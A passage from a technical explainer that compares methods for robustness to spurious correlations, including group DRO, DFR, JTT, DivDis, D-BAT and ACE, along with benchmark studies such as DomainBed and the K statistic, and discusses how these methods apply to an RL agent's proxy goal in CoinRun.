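Training then adjusts the model's parameters using the example's loss multiplied by q(g). For a model that follows the background, with all four weights starting at 0.25 and a step size η of 1, one update for each group moves the weights to about 0.13 for each common group and 0.37 for each rare one.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the three methods, choosing for each the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

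| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Most of the gain on the two image datasets came from reweighting alone. On MultiNLI, reweighting did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it gave too much weight to the rarest group and too little to the others.

The cow example leaves out that a large network can memorize. A network could follow the background on 950 photographs and memorize the other 50. Its training loss would then be near zero in every group, so reweighting the losses or taking the maximum over groups would change little. This happened on Waterbirds. With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both classified every training image correctly but reached only 60.0% and 76.9% accuracy on the worst test group. With a stronger parameter penalty, which made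 memorization harder, group DRO reached 84.6%. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant, because small groups tend to do worse at test time than in training. That raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), needs group labels for only a small set of examples. It trains a whole network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DFR assumes that ERM has learned features of the animal but that the last layer gives them too little weight. If the network never learned those features, retraining the last layer can't supply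 them.

### A few counterexamples that nobody has marked

Just Train Twice (JTT), from a 2021 paper of that name by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, doesn't need group labels for its training data. It trains a first model briefly with ERM and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on all the data, counting each of those examples λ times.

If the first model follows the background, it gets the 50 unusual photographs wrong. Even with λ = 2, the animal rule then has the lower error rate in the second round, because it still has 8% while the background rule now has 100 errors out of 1,050, or 9.5%.

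*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) places JTT in a family of methods that find minority examples by their difficulty. Difficulty is an imperfect guide because the first model would also fail on mislabelled photographs, and JTT would then give those wrong labels more influence. The length of the first round also matters, as it did for the related method EIIL on UrbanCars. JTT does need some extra labels, since Lee and colleagues note that it uses labelled data from the target distribution to choose its settings.

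### Why weights cannot resolve a complete correlation

Now delete the 50 unusual photographs. Reweighting would give each missing group a weight of one divided by zero, but even an infinite weight would have no photograph to multiply. Suppose the animal rule is perfect too, so that both rules give the same output on every photograph that remains. Then for any weights wᵢ,

Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓ(background rule on photograph i) = Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓ(animal rule on photograph i)

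Both rules are also equally good on the worst remaining group, so group DRO can't separate them either. If the animal rule makes errors on half-hidden animals, every choice of weights favours the background rule, which makes none. The training data contains no counterexamples for JTT to find. DFR can work only if its small retraining set comes from a different source and includes cows on sand.

Only the network's inductive bias could still tip training towards the animal.

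### Unlabelled examples from the target distribution

Photographs from the place where the classifier will work may include cows on sand, even if nobody has labelled them. An animal classifier and a background classifier disagree on those photographs, which makes it possible to find both. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all do this by training two or more classifiers that fit the labelled data but disagree on the unlabelled data. For two classifiers f₁ and f₂, the loss is

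(loss of f₁ on labelled data) + (loss of f₂ on labelled data) + α · D(f₁, f₂)

where D measures how far their answers on the unlabelled data are from the desired pattern, and α is its weight. Someone then has to choose between the two classifiers, for which a few labels are enough.

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains the two classifiers to be statistically independent. Let p(a, b) be the share of unlabelled examples to which f₁ gives answer a and f₂ gives answer b, and let p₁(a) and p₂(b) be the shares for each classifier separately. The loss is their mutual information:

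D = Σ over a and b of p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p₁(a) · p₂(b)) ]

This is zero when one classifier's answer gives no information about the other's. Another term keeps each classifier's mix of answers close to an expected one, which stops it from calling every unlabelled photograph a cow. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every photograph even though they use the same feature.

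DivDis chooses between the classifiers using labels for the examples where they differ most. Under complete correlation, DivDis with four such labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels. A person can instead choose by looking at heat maps that show which part of the image each classifier uses. This requires no target labels.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains the classifiers to disagree as much as possible. If f(0) and f(1) are the probabilities a classifier gives to the two answers, the loss is the average over the unlabelled examples of

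D = −log[ f₁(0) · f₂(1) + f₁(1) · f₂(0) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two answers differ. The loss is about 3.9 if both classifiers are 99% sure that a photograph shows a cow, and about 0.02 if each is 99% sure of a different answer.

This loss rests on a worst-case argument. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that the intended rule is among the rules that fit the training data. Nobody can measure how often the first classifier disagrees with the intended rule on unlabelled data, but it can't be more often than the classifier disagrees with the rule that differs from it most while still fitting the training data. D-BAT trains a classifier to approximate that rule. The first classifier is an ordinary ERM model, and D-BAT trains the classifiers one after the other because training them together proved unstable.

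ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, encourages disagreement on only some of the examples. The user chooses a lower bound on the mix rate. In each batch, ACE picks the k examples that the current classifiers are most likely to answer (0, 1) and the k they are most likely to answer (1, 0), where k is half the lower bound times the size of the batch. With batches of 64 images, a lower bound of 0.5 gives k = 16 and a bound of 0.1 gives k = 3. The loss is

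D = (1/k) Σ over the first k of [ −log f₁(0) − log f₂(1) ] + (1/k) Σ over the second k of [ −log f₁(1) − log f₂(0) ]

so the classifiers become more confident in the disagreements they already have. The rest of the batch doesn't enter this loss. During training, the bound rises gradually from zero to the chosen value.

### The mix rate each loss assumes

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs: 40 cows on grass, 40 camels on sand, 10 cows on sand and 10 camels on grass. The developer hopes to find two classifiers, one for the animal and one for the background. This correct pair disagrees on 20 of the photographs, so the mix rate is 0.2. Each loss treats the pair differently.

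| Method | Mix rate at which the correct pair minimizes the loss | Result at a mix rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.5, if both features are evenly balanced | Correct pair has a loss of 0.19; a pair that disagrees on 50 photographs can reach zero |
| D-BAT | 1 | Correct pair incurs a large loss on the 80 photographs where it agrees |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 0.1 or more | Correct pair can reach zero; 10 of the 20 conflicts don't enter the loss |
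| ACE, bound 0.5 | 0.5 or more | Loss pushes for disagreement on 50 photographs, though only 20 contain a conflict |

Daniels and colleagues prove the conditions in the middle column. DivDis's preferred mix rate changes when the classes are unbalanced. In their version of CelebA, for example, the two features are almost exactly independent at a mix rate of 0.75. They also point out that meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because other pairs of classifiers may score equally well. Two identical classifiers that fit the labelled data also minimize the ERM loss, so ERM alone doesn't separate the features.

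Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much these assumptions matter for DivDis and D-BAT. They joined pictures of the digits 0 and 1 to pictures of cars and trucks. In the labelled data, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, and the researchers varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when the digit and the vehicle always conflicted, and DivDis when they were independent. Away from these settings, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Changing the weight α or adding more classifiers did not make up for the loss. These figures are always for the better classifier, so the drops come from the search for candidates and not from a bad choice between them.

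Benoit and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the model. They tried several architectures and forms of pretraining on a completely correlated version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles. Switching from the best model to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No model was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy didn't reliably indicate which model to choose. Training more classifiers didn't close the gap either. On Waterbirds, D-BAT with its second-best model scored 57.1% on the worst group with either two or five classifiers.

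The best model can also change when only the unlabelled data changes. Using ordinary photographs, Benoit and colleagues built two sets of unlabelled data for the same labelled set. With one, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18, a convolutional network. With the other, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%. They deliberately produced this reversal by choosing data in which the intended rule opposed the shortcut that one of the networks tended to learn first. A ranking of remedies can therefore depend on the deployment data even when the task, labels and training images stay fixed.

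They also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. In a two-class problem, almost twice as many classifiers as there are test examples can all fit the training data and disagree with one another on at least half of the test data, without any of them doing better than chance. In practice two classifiers are often enough, so the network's inductive bias must favor features that people would recognize.

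### ACE across mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets with complete correlations, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Three were simple: points on a grid, digits joined to clothes, and digits joined to vehicles. The others were versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI without the labelled counterexamples. They scored each method by its improvement over ERM in accuracy on both features, averaged over the six datasets. They used test labels to match classifiers to features.

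ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 and got worse as the mix rate rose. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as the theory predicts. A user would therefore need a rough idea of the mix rate to choose between the two versions of ACE.

Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate by running ACE with a series of lower bounds and finding the point where its loss on held-out data gets worse. This gave a very strong signal on the simple image datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, they chose the cut-off using the true mix rates and test results, which a developer would not have.

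The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues used a weight of at least 0.1 for its disagreement term on five of the six datasets, although they report that D-BAT's inventors found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. They had no principled way to choose the weight without target labels. Some of them work for Aligned AI, which partly funded the research and has applied for a patent on ACE.

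They also tried the standard Waterbirds dataset, whose correlation is incomplete. The table shows accuracy in percent when the methods had only bird labels.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

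On the worst group, ACE with the low bound was well behind DivDis and barely ahead of ERM. ACE with the higher bound led DivDis by about three points, a small lead given that DivDis's results varied by eight points between runs. With that bound, ACE had a clearer advantage in recognizing the background, which matters if the aim is to recover both features. D-BAT did worse than ERM, but its average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6% when one of its classifiers could learn from background labels. Without them, its first classifier probably relied on a mix of bird and background, so the second had no single feature to oppose.

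All of these worst-group figures are far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with group DRO. The experiments differed in other ways, but group DRO seems to make much better use of labelled counterexamples and group labels when they exist. The disagreement methods are mainly for cases where they don't.

Even then, Daniels and colleagues warn that the two classifiers may disagree on features unrelated to either concept, as long as both still fit the labelled data. For example, if the unlabelled photographs were taken at dusk, one classifier might learn to change its answers in dim light. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing classifiers without a separate set of unlabelled OOD examples, which would remove one practical obstacle. A developer would still need some reason to think the disagreements were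 about the right features.

### The same information for an agent

In CoinRun, where the proxy goal is the right-hand end of the level, each kind of information has a counterpart.

| Information | Methods | Counterpart for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled environments | IRM | Batches of training levels in which the coin is at the end with different frequencies, and a record of each level's batch |
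| Group labels | Reweighting, group DRO, DFR | A mark on each level that shows whether the coin is at the end |
| Unmarked counterexamples | JTT | A few training levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Unlabelled target data | DivDis, D-BAT, ACE | Recordings from deployment, without rewards |

Environments may be the easiest to obtain, because developers often know which simulator, customer or task an episode came from. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which a fictional student suggests treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. But in the original game the coin is at the end of every training level, so the correlation would be complete in every environment, however the levels were divided.

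To assign group labels, someone must have thought of the proxy goal in advance. This is easy in CoinRun, where the researchers created the ambiguity, but for a general-purpose agent it means predicting which feature the agent will follow. JTT doesn't require this foresight, but it has to identify the informative episodes by their low reward. An agent can also get low reward because a level is hard, and extra training on hard levels would improve its skill without necessarily changing its goal.

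The remaining option is to use unlabelled recordings, as Armstrong and colleagues did when they applied ACE to CoinRun. A developer can collect target images for a photo classifier before training the final model, but an agent's recordings depend on the policy that produced them. In the experiment with apples and shields, recordings as short as the 25-step training episodes would rarely have included the situation that exposed the wrong goal.

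The mix rate would be the share of recorded situations in which the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. Nobody sets this number in deployment, and it could be far below the lowest rate that Daniels and colleagues tested. If the goals conflicted in one situation out of 1,000, most batches of 64 would contain no conflict, and a lower bound of 0.1 would make ACE push for disagreement on about 100 times too many situations.

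Someone would also have to choose between the candidate goals by judging a few situations in which they conflict. With photographs, both classifiers can classify the same image, and a person can label it afterwards. But two policies soon reach different situations, so they have to be compared from the same recorded moment. Unless the agent waits for the person's judgment, it will already have acted on one of the goals.

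## Whether the benchmarks agree on which method is best

The inventors of a method usually report that it beats ERM, but they also choose the datasets, the network and how much to tune each method. Several groups have therefore rerun many methods under the same rules. In these tests, the methods' lead over ERM often shrank, and their ranking depended on the dataset and on how the researchers picked the final model.

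### DomainBed and the choice of a final model

Each method has settings, such as the learning rate, and each combination of settings produces a different model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among these models.

Their test suite, DomainBed, compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset consists of several domains, which play the role of IRM's environments. The domains of PACS, for example, are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time for testing, trained on the rest, and gave every method 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. They then applied three selection rules:

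- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** holds back each training domain in turn and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the domain held back.
- **The oracle** picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the test domain, which a developer would not have.

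The table shows test accuracy in percent. CORAL and MMD are methods that make a network's features look statistically similar across domains.

| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
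| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than a point under any rule. On Colored MNIST, IRM led by almost 12 points with the oracle but was roughly level with ERM otherwise. (These figures are lower than IRM's original lead of 50 points partly because each of the three environments takes a turn as the test.)

The model-selection rule matters so much on Colored MNIST because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the original training environments. Selecting for accuracy on similar images will therefore pick a model that uses colour, even if IRM has also produced one that doesn't. Leave-one-domain-out selection leaves only one environment for training, because one of the three is hidden and another is held back, and IRM needs at least two to detect that colour's reliability varies. IRM's large advantage thus depended on labelled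 test images, which it is supposed to work without.

The near-tie on the other datasets is weaker evidence about shortcuts. Their domains mostly differ in image style or source, and none has a planted feature whose relationship to the label reverses. DomainBed's version of DRO also gave more weight to difficult domains rather than to groups defined by a shortcut, so it did not test whether group labels help. ERM did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and more varied training images than most earlier work. It scored 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published result they found. They note that the other methods might also improve with the same techniques.

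### Balanced data as a competitor

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) used four datasets with known shortcuts: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments, labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims can act as shortcuts. The paper compared ERM, JTT and group DRO with two simple ways of balancing the data, reweighting and subsampling. Subsampling discards examples until every group, or every class, is as small as the smallest one.

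The researchers ran each method with 50 random combinations of settings, five times per combination. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets. For the first column, they chose the final model by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels. For the second, they chose it by average accuracy. For the third, they had group labels but considered only models with a weak parameter penalty and no early stopping.

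| Method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy | Weak penalty, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Reweighting by group | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Reweighting by class | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 64.2 |
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Subsampling by class | 69.6 | 45.2 | 61.1 |

Group DRO ranked highest only in the first column, and its lead there came entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method scored 69.6%. On the other three datasets, subsampling by group averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is mild. Negation words occur in only 7% of the training pairs, so full balancing discards a lot of useful data to remove a cue that rarely applies.

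Subsampling Waterbirds by group leaves four groups of 56 images, or 224 of the original 4,795. A network pretrained on ImageNet and trained on those 224 images reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst group, the best result of the seven methods. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

Tuning also changed how much the remedies seemed to help. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO beat ERM by almost 28 points on Waterbirds. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the same kind of network and found a lead of less than two points (87.1% to 85.5%), mainly because ERM did much better. Both teams chose models by worst-group validation accuracy, so the wider search for good ERM settings likely explains most of the change. A new method's 20-point lead over a lightly tuned ERM may therefore be due only to ERM's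 lack of tuning.

The second column is closest to what a developer who doesn't know the shortcut would face. Even JTT, which trains without group labels, scored below ERM when the validation set had no group labels either.

### Twenty methods and four kinds of shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, extended the comparison to 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Using their test suite, SubpopBench, they tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and reran the best combination with three random seeds. They sorted the datasets by their main problem: a spurious correlation, a rare class, a rare attribute (such as an uncommon background), or an attribute missing from the training data.

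Several of the best methods trained a network's features with ERM and then retrained the final classifier on balanced data, as DFR does. This retraining raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those with rare classes. It made no difference on datasets with rare attributes and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on those with missing attributes. A ranking averaged over all 12 datasets therefore depends on how many of each kind it includes.

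Yang and colleagues were more optimistic about selecting models without group labels. On six datasets, stopping training when overall validation accuracy peaked gave worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping when accuracy on the worst *class* peaked, which requires only the ordinary labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

Selecting by worst-class accuracy will not work everywhere, though. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, each class contains the same small share of counterexamples, so the background rule gets 95% of both the cows and the camels right. The animal rule gets 92% of each, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would favor the background rule.

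The ranking of methods also depends on the score used. On some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for some class were false alarms. A hospital that wanted few false alarms could rank the same models in nearly the opposite order.

### Later tests and larger pretrained models

Most of these comparisons used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model from 2018, for text. Larger pretrained models have since made some of the older benchmarks much easier. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports results for CLIP, a family of models pretrained on captioned images. A simple classifier trained with ERM on CLIP's features averaged between 95.0% and 98.6% on PACS, depending on model size, so even a perfect method could add only 1.4 points to the highest score. The paper's own method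 helped medium-sized models more than the largest ones, which gained little or nothing.

Other studies with CLIP disagree about how much special methods still add:

- *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) raised the average of an ERM variant on three datasets from 77.0% to 78.1%. It also criticizes existing benchmarks for having too few classes and images to test such models properly.
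- *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 79.0% for its method on five datasets and 74.3% for ERM.
- *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found little difference between fine-tuning methods on test data fairly close to the training data, but its own method pulled ahead on more distant data.

All three results come from people proposing a method, so, unlike DomainBed's reruns, they are not neutral. Still, the third result suggests that some ties between methods occur because the tests are easy, and would disappear on harder ones.

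Shortcut remedies still help pretrained networks. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) trained only the last layer of pretrained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across settings, while the average for methods such as DFR and balanced subsampling ranged from 63% to 95%. The choice of pretraining also has a large effect. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with pretraining on larger and more varied image collections.

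Balancing may not be as useful outside classification. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) studies shortcuts in regression, where a model predicts a number. In one of its comparisons, ERM had an overall error of 0.504, resampling 0.506 and reweighting 0.522. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods and found that none was best in every case.

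*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested remedies with far less data. Most of its training sets had 800 images, and in some versions the shortcut agreed with the label 98% of the time. The rare groups had eight training images and two validation images each, so validation accuracy for each could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The study compared DFR and group DRO with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions to remove the shortcut.

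The best and worst methods can swap places when the shortcut is distributed differently. Delzer and Bender made two versions of Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue, with a colour tint as the shortcut. In the first version, the tint was common in one class and rare in the other. In the second, it appeared in half the images of one class and was rare in the other. DFR had the lowest average accuracy across the groups in the first version (63.2%) and the highest in the second (81.8%). RR-ClArC, an explanation-based method, went from highest (81.3%) to lowest (75.1%), slightly below the uncorrected model.

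Some of these reversals may be noise from the tiny validation groups. On a version of CelebA with a watermark as the shortcut, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with error-prone automatic ones. Better labels should not make a method so much worse, and Delzer and Bender attribute such results to unreliable model selection. Bender co-invented CFKD, the method that did best overall, and the experiments used a model trained on balanced data in place of the human expert CFKD requires. DFR also had to reuse training images, which probably weakened it.

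DFR normally retrains on held-out images, which may inflate its score on Waterbirds. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Waterbirds is the only one of four common benchmarks whose groups have different proportions in the training and validation sets. Its validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set, so a method that can learn from the validation set gets more than twice as many examples of the rarest group.

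### Correlating the benchmarks

These studies all compare methods, but Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compare the benchmarks for convergent validity. They used the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published to calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlated across methods.

Methods' results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their results on CelebA, and negatively correlated with their results on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in six contexts such as grass or dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues rule out that the negative correlation arose because all methods scored about the same on one benchmark, since the standard deviation across methods was 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++.

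Some of the disagreement could still be noise. Yang and colleagues found that, among models trained and chosen without group labels, DFR was the best method on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%). ERM scored only three points lower on NICO++ (35.0%), and both NICO++ scores varied by about four points between runs. Noise of that size would weaken the correlation between two benchmarks even if they measured the same thing. NICO++ also tests a different problem from Waterbirds, because some combinations of object and context are missing from its training data, and Yang and colleagues do not count spurious correlation among its main shifts.

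Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a shortcut benchmark:

1. **ERM failure.** A model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
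3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues use a statistic, K, that measures how much harder the shortcut makes the task for a particular kind of model. They train the model once with ERM and once with reweighting by group, then compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

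K = log [ P(correct labels | images, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | images, ERM model) ]

Suppose the worst group consisted of one photograph of a waterbird on land. If the reweighted model gave "waterbird" a probability of 0.6 and the ERM model gave it 0.2, K would be log 3, or about 1.1. K is zero if reweighting makes no difference and negative if it makes things worse.

K depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label, and on how easy the shortcut and the intended feature are to learn. Simpler statistics measure only the correlation. K fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which made the shortcut harder to use, and rose when they added noise to the birds. Replacing reweighting with group DRO in the formula gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97.

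### Reading the table of K

Bell and colleagues score convergent validity by plotting a benchmark's correlation with each of the others against the difference in K and fitting a straight line. The score is how steeply the line slopes downward.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
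| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

In the Waterbirds row, the ERM model's accuracy varies across groups with a standard deviation of 12.65 points, and worst-group accuracy varies across methods with a standard deviation of 5.31 points. A benchmark's expected correlation with Waterbirds falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference between their K values. CelebA's K is 1.07 higher than that of Waterbirds, so its correlation with Waterbirds should be about 0.44 lower than that of a benchmark with the same K as Waterbirds. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which differs from that of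 Waterbirds by 1.79, so its correlation should be about 0.73 lower.

ImageNetBG, which tests whether classifiers rely on backgrounds, fails all three requirements. ERM does about equally well on all of the benchmark's groups, and the methods score about the same. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check. Its attribute is geographic region, which models find very hard to detect, so its failure is reassuring.

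The conclusion about MultiNLI is less certain. K depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that values from ResNet can't be compared with values from BERT. But only two of the benchmarks consist of text, so the convergent validity scores for those two must be based almost entirely on such comparisons. MultiNLI also separates methods better than Waterbirds does, and group DRO had its clearest advantage over balancing on MultiNLI. So a low K on MultiNLI doesn't mean the choice of method is unimportant there.

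Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the Waterbirds scripts, keeping the group sizes and replacing the water and land scenes with urban and rural ones. Agreement between the two shows that a result survives a change of backgrounds, but is weak evidence about benchmarks that differ in more than that. The best method differed even between these two. LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, was best on Waterbirds, and reweighting was best on Citybirds, where LISA scored two points below reweighting and one point below group DRO. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with almost the same K as Waterbirds, is a more informative comparison.

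DFR came first on Waterbirds in the published figures, but not when Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves using the same procedure as Yang and colleagues. Across 11 benchmarks in Bell and colleagues' runs, eight different methods came first.

### Choosing the winner on the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners calculate K for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that performed best on it. They tested this procedure on eight datasets, treating each in turn as a new problem. One, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects from different regions of the world. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of this procedure and two simpler policies: always using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and always resampling so that every group appears equally often,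 which had the best average over the valid benchmarks.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Winner on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
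| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |
| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

The recipe gave the best or joint-best result on five of the eight datasets. Where it was the sole best, it beat the better of the two simple policies by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and on MetaShift it did 7.7 points worse than resampling. On average, always resampling did slightly better than following the recipe.

MetaShift, in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors, shows a gap in the procedure. Its K is 0.18, and the closest valid benchmark is Colored MNIST, at 0.80. The procedure still recommends a method because it sets no limit on how far away the closest benchmark can be. Without MetaShift, the procedure would have beaten resampling by an average of half a point. The test was also easier than a real application would be, because Waterbirds and Citybirds each had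 a near-copy available as the closest benchmark.

Similarity may still be useful if researchers measure more than one aspect of it. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a small network to choose among ERM, group DRO and three ways of correcting for imbalance. They created 720 versions of CelebA tasks that varied in size, shortcut and imbalance, and described each to the network by features such as the number of examples and the strength of the correlation. They counted a choice as suitable if its worst-group error was within five points of the best method's.

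With features from a ResNet-18, the network made a suitable choice for 75.0% of new CelebA tasks. A selector that looked up the most similar tasks did so for 38.6%, and random choice for 28.5%. The look-up used Jiang and Teney's own features, so this comparison doesn't test K directly. The improvement in worst-group error was smaller. That error was 47.7% with the network, 49.3% with the look-up and 49.8% when the larger groups were always subsampled. Perfect choices would have given 44.9%.

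The selector also worked on MetaShift tasks without further training, with an error of 39.0%, compared with 40.1% for the best fixed method. Its rules generally favoured subsampling for severe shifts with plenty of data, and ERM or oversampling for mild ones. Jiang and Teney used the same settings throughout, so they did not test whether the choices would change if each method were tuned separately. They leave tests on real-world shifts to later work.

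Calculating K requires group labels for both training and test data. Someone with those labels could also train several methods and compare their worst-group accuracy directly, so the recipe mainly saves computing time. It doesn't help when the shortcut is unknown. It also doesn't apply when the correlation is complete, as in the original CoinRun levels, because the reweighted model in the formula for K needs examples from every group.

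## Whether gains carry over to natural shifts

Even if every shortcut benchmark ranked the methods identically, the ranking might not hold under natural shifts. Researchers have therefore tested many of the methods on photographs, tissue slides and patient records with naturally occurring shifts, where they seldom beat ERM. Critics reply that most natural test sets could not have shown an advantage, because models that rely on shortcuts also do well on them.

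### Early tests

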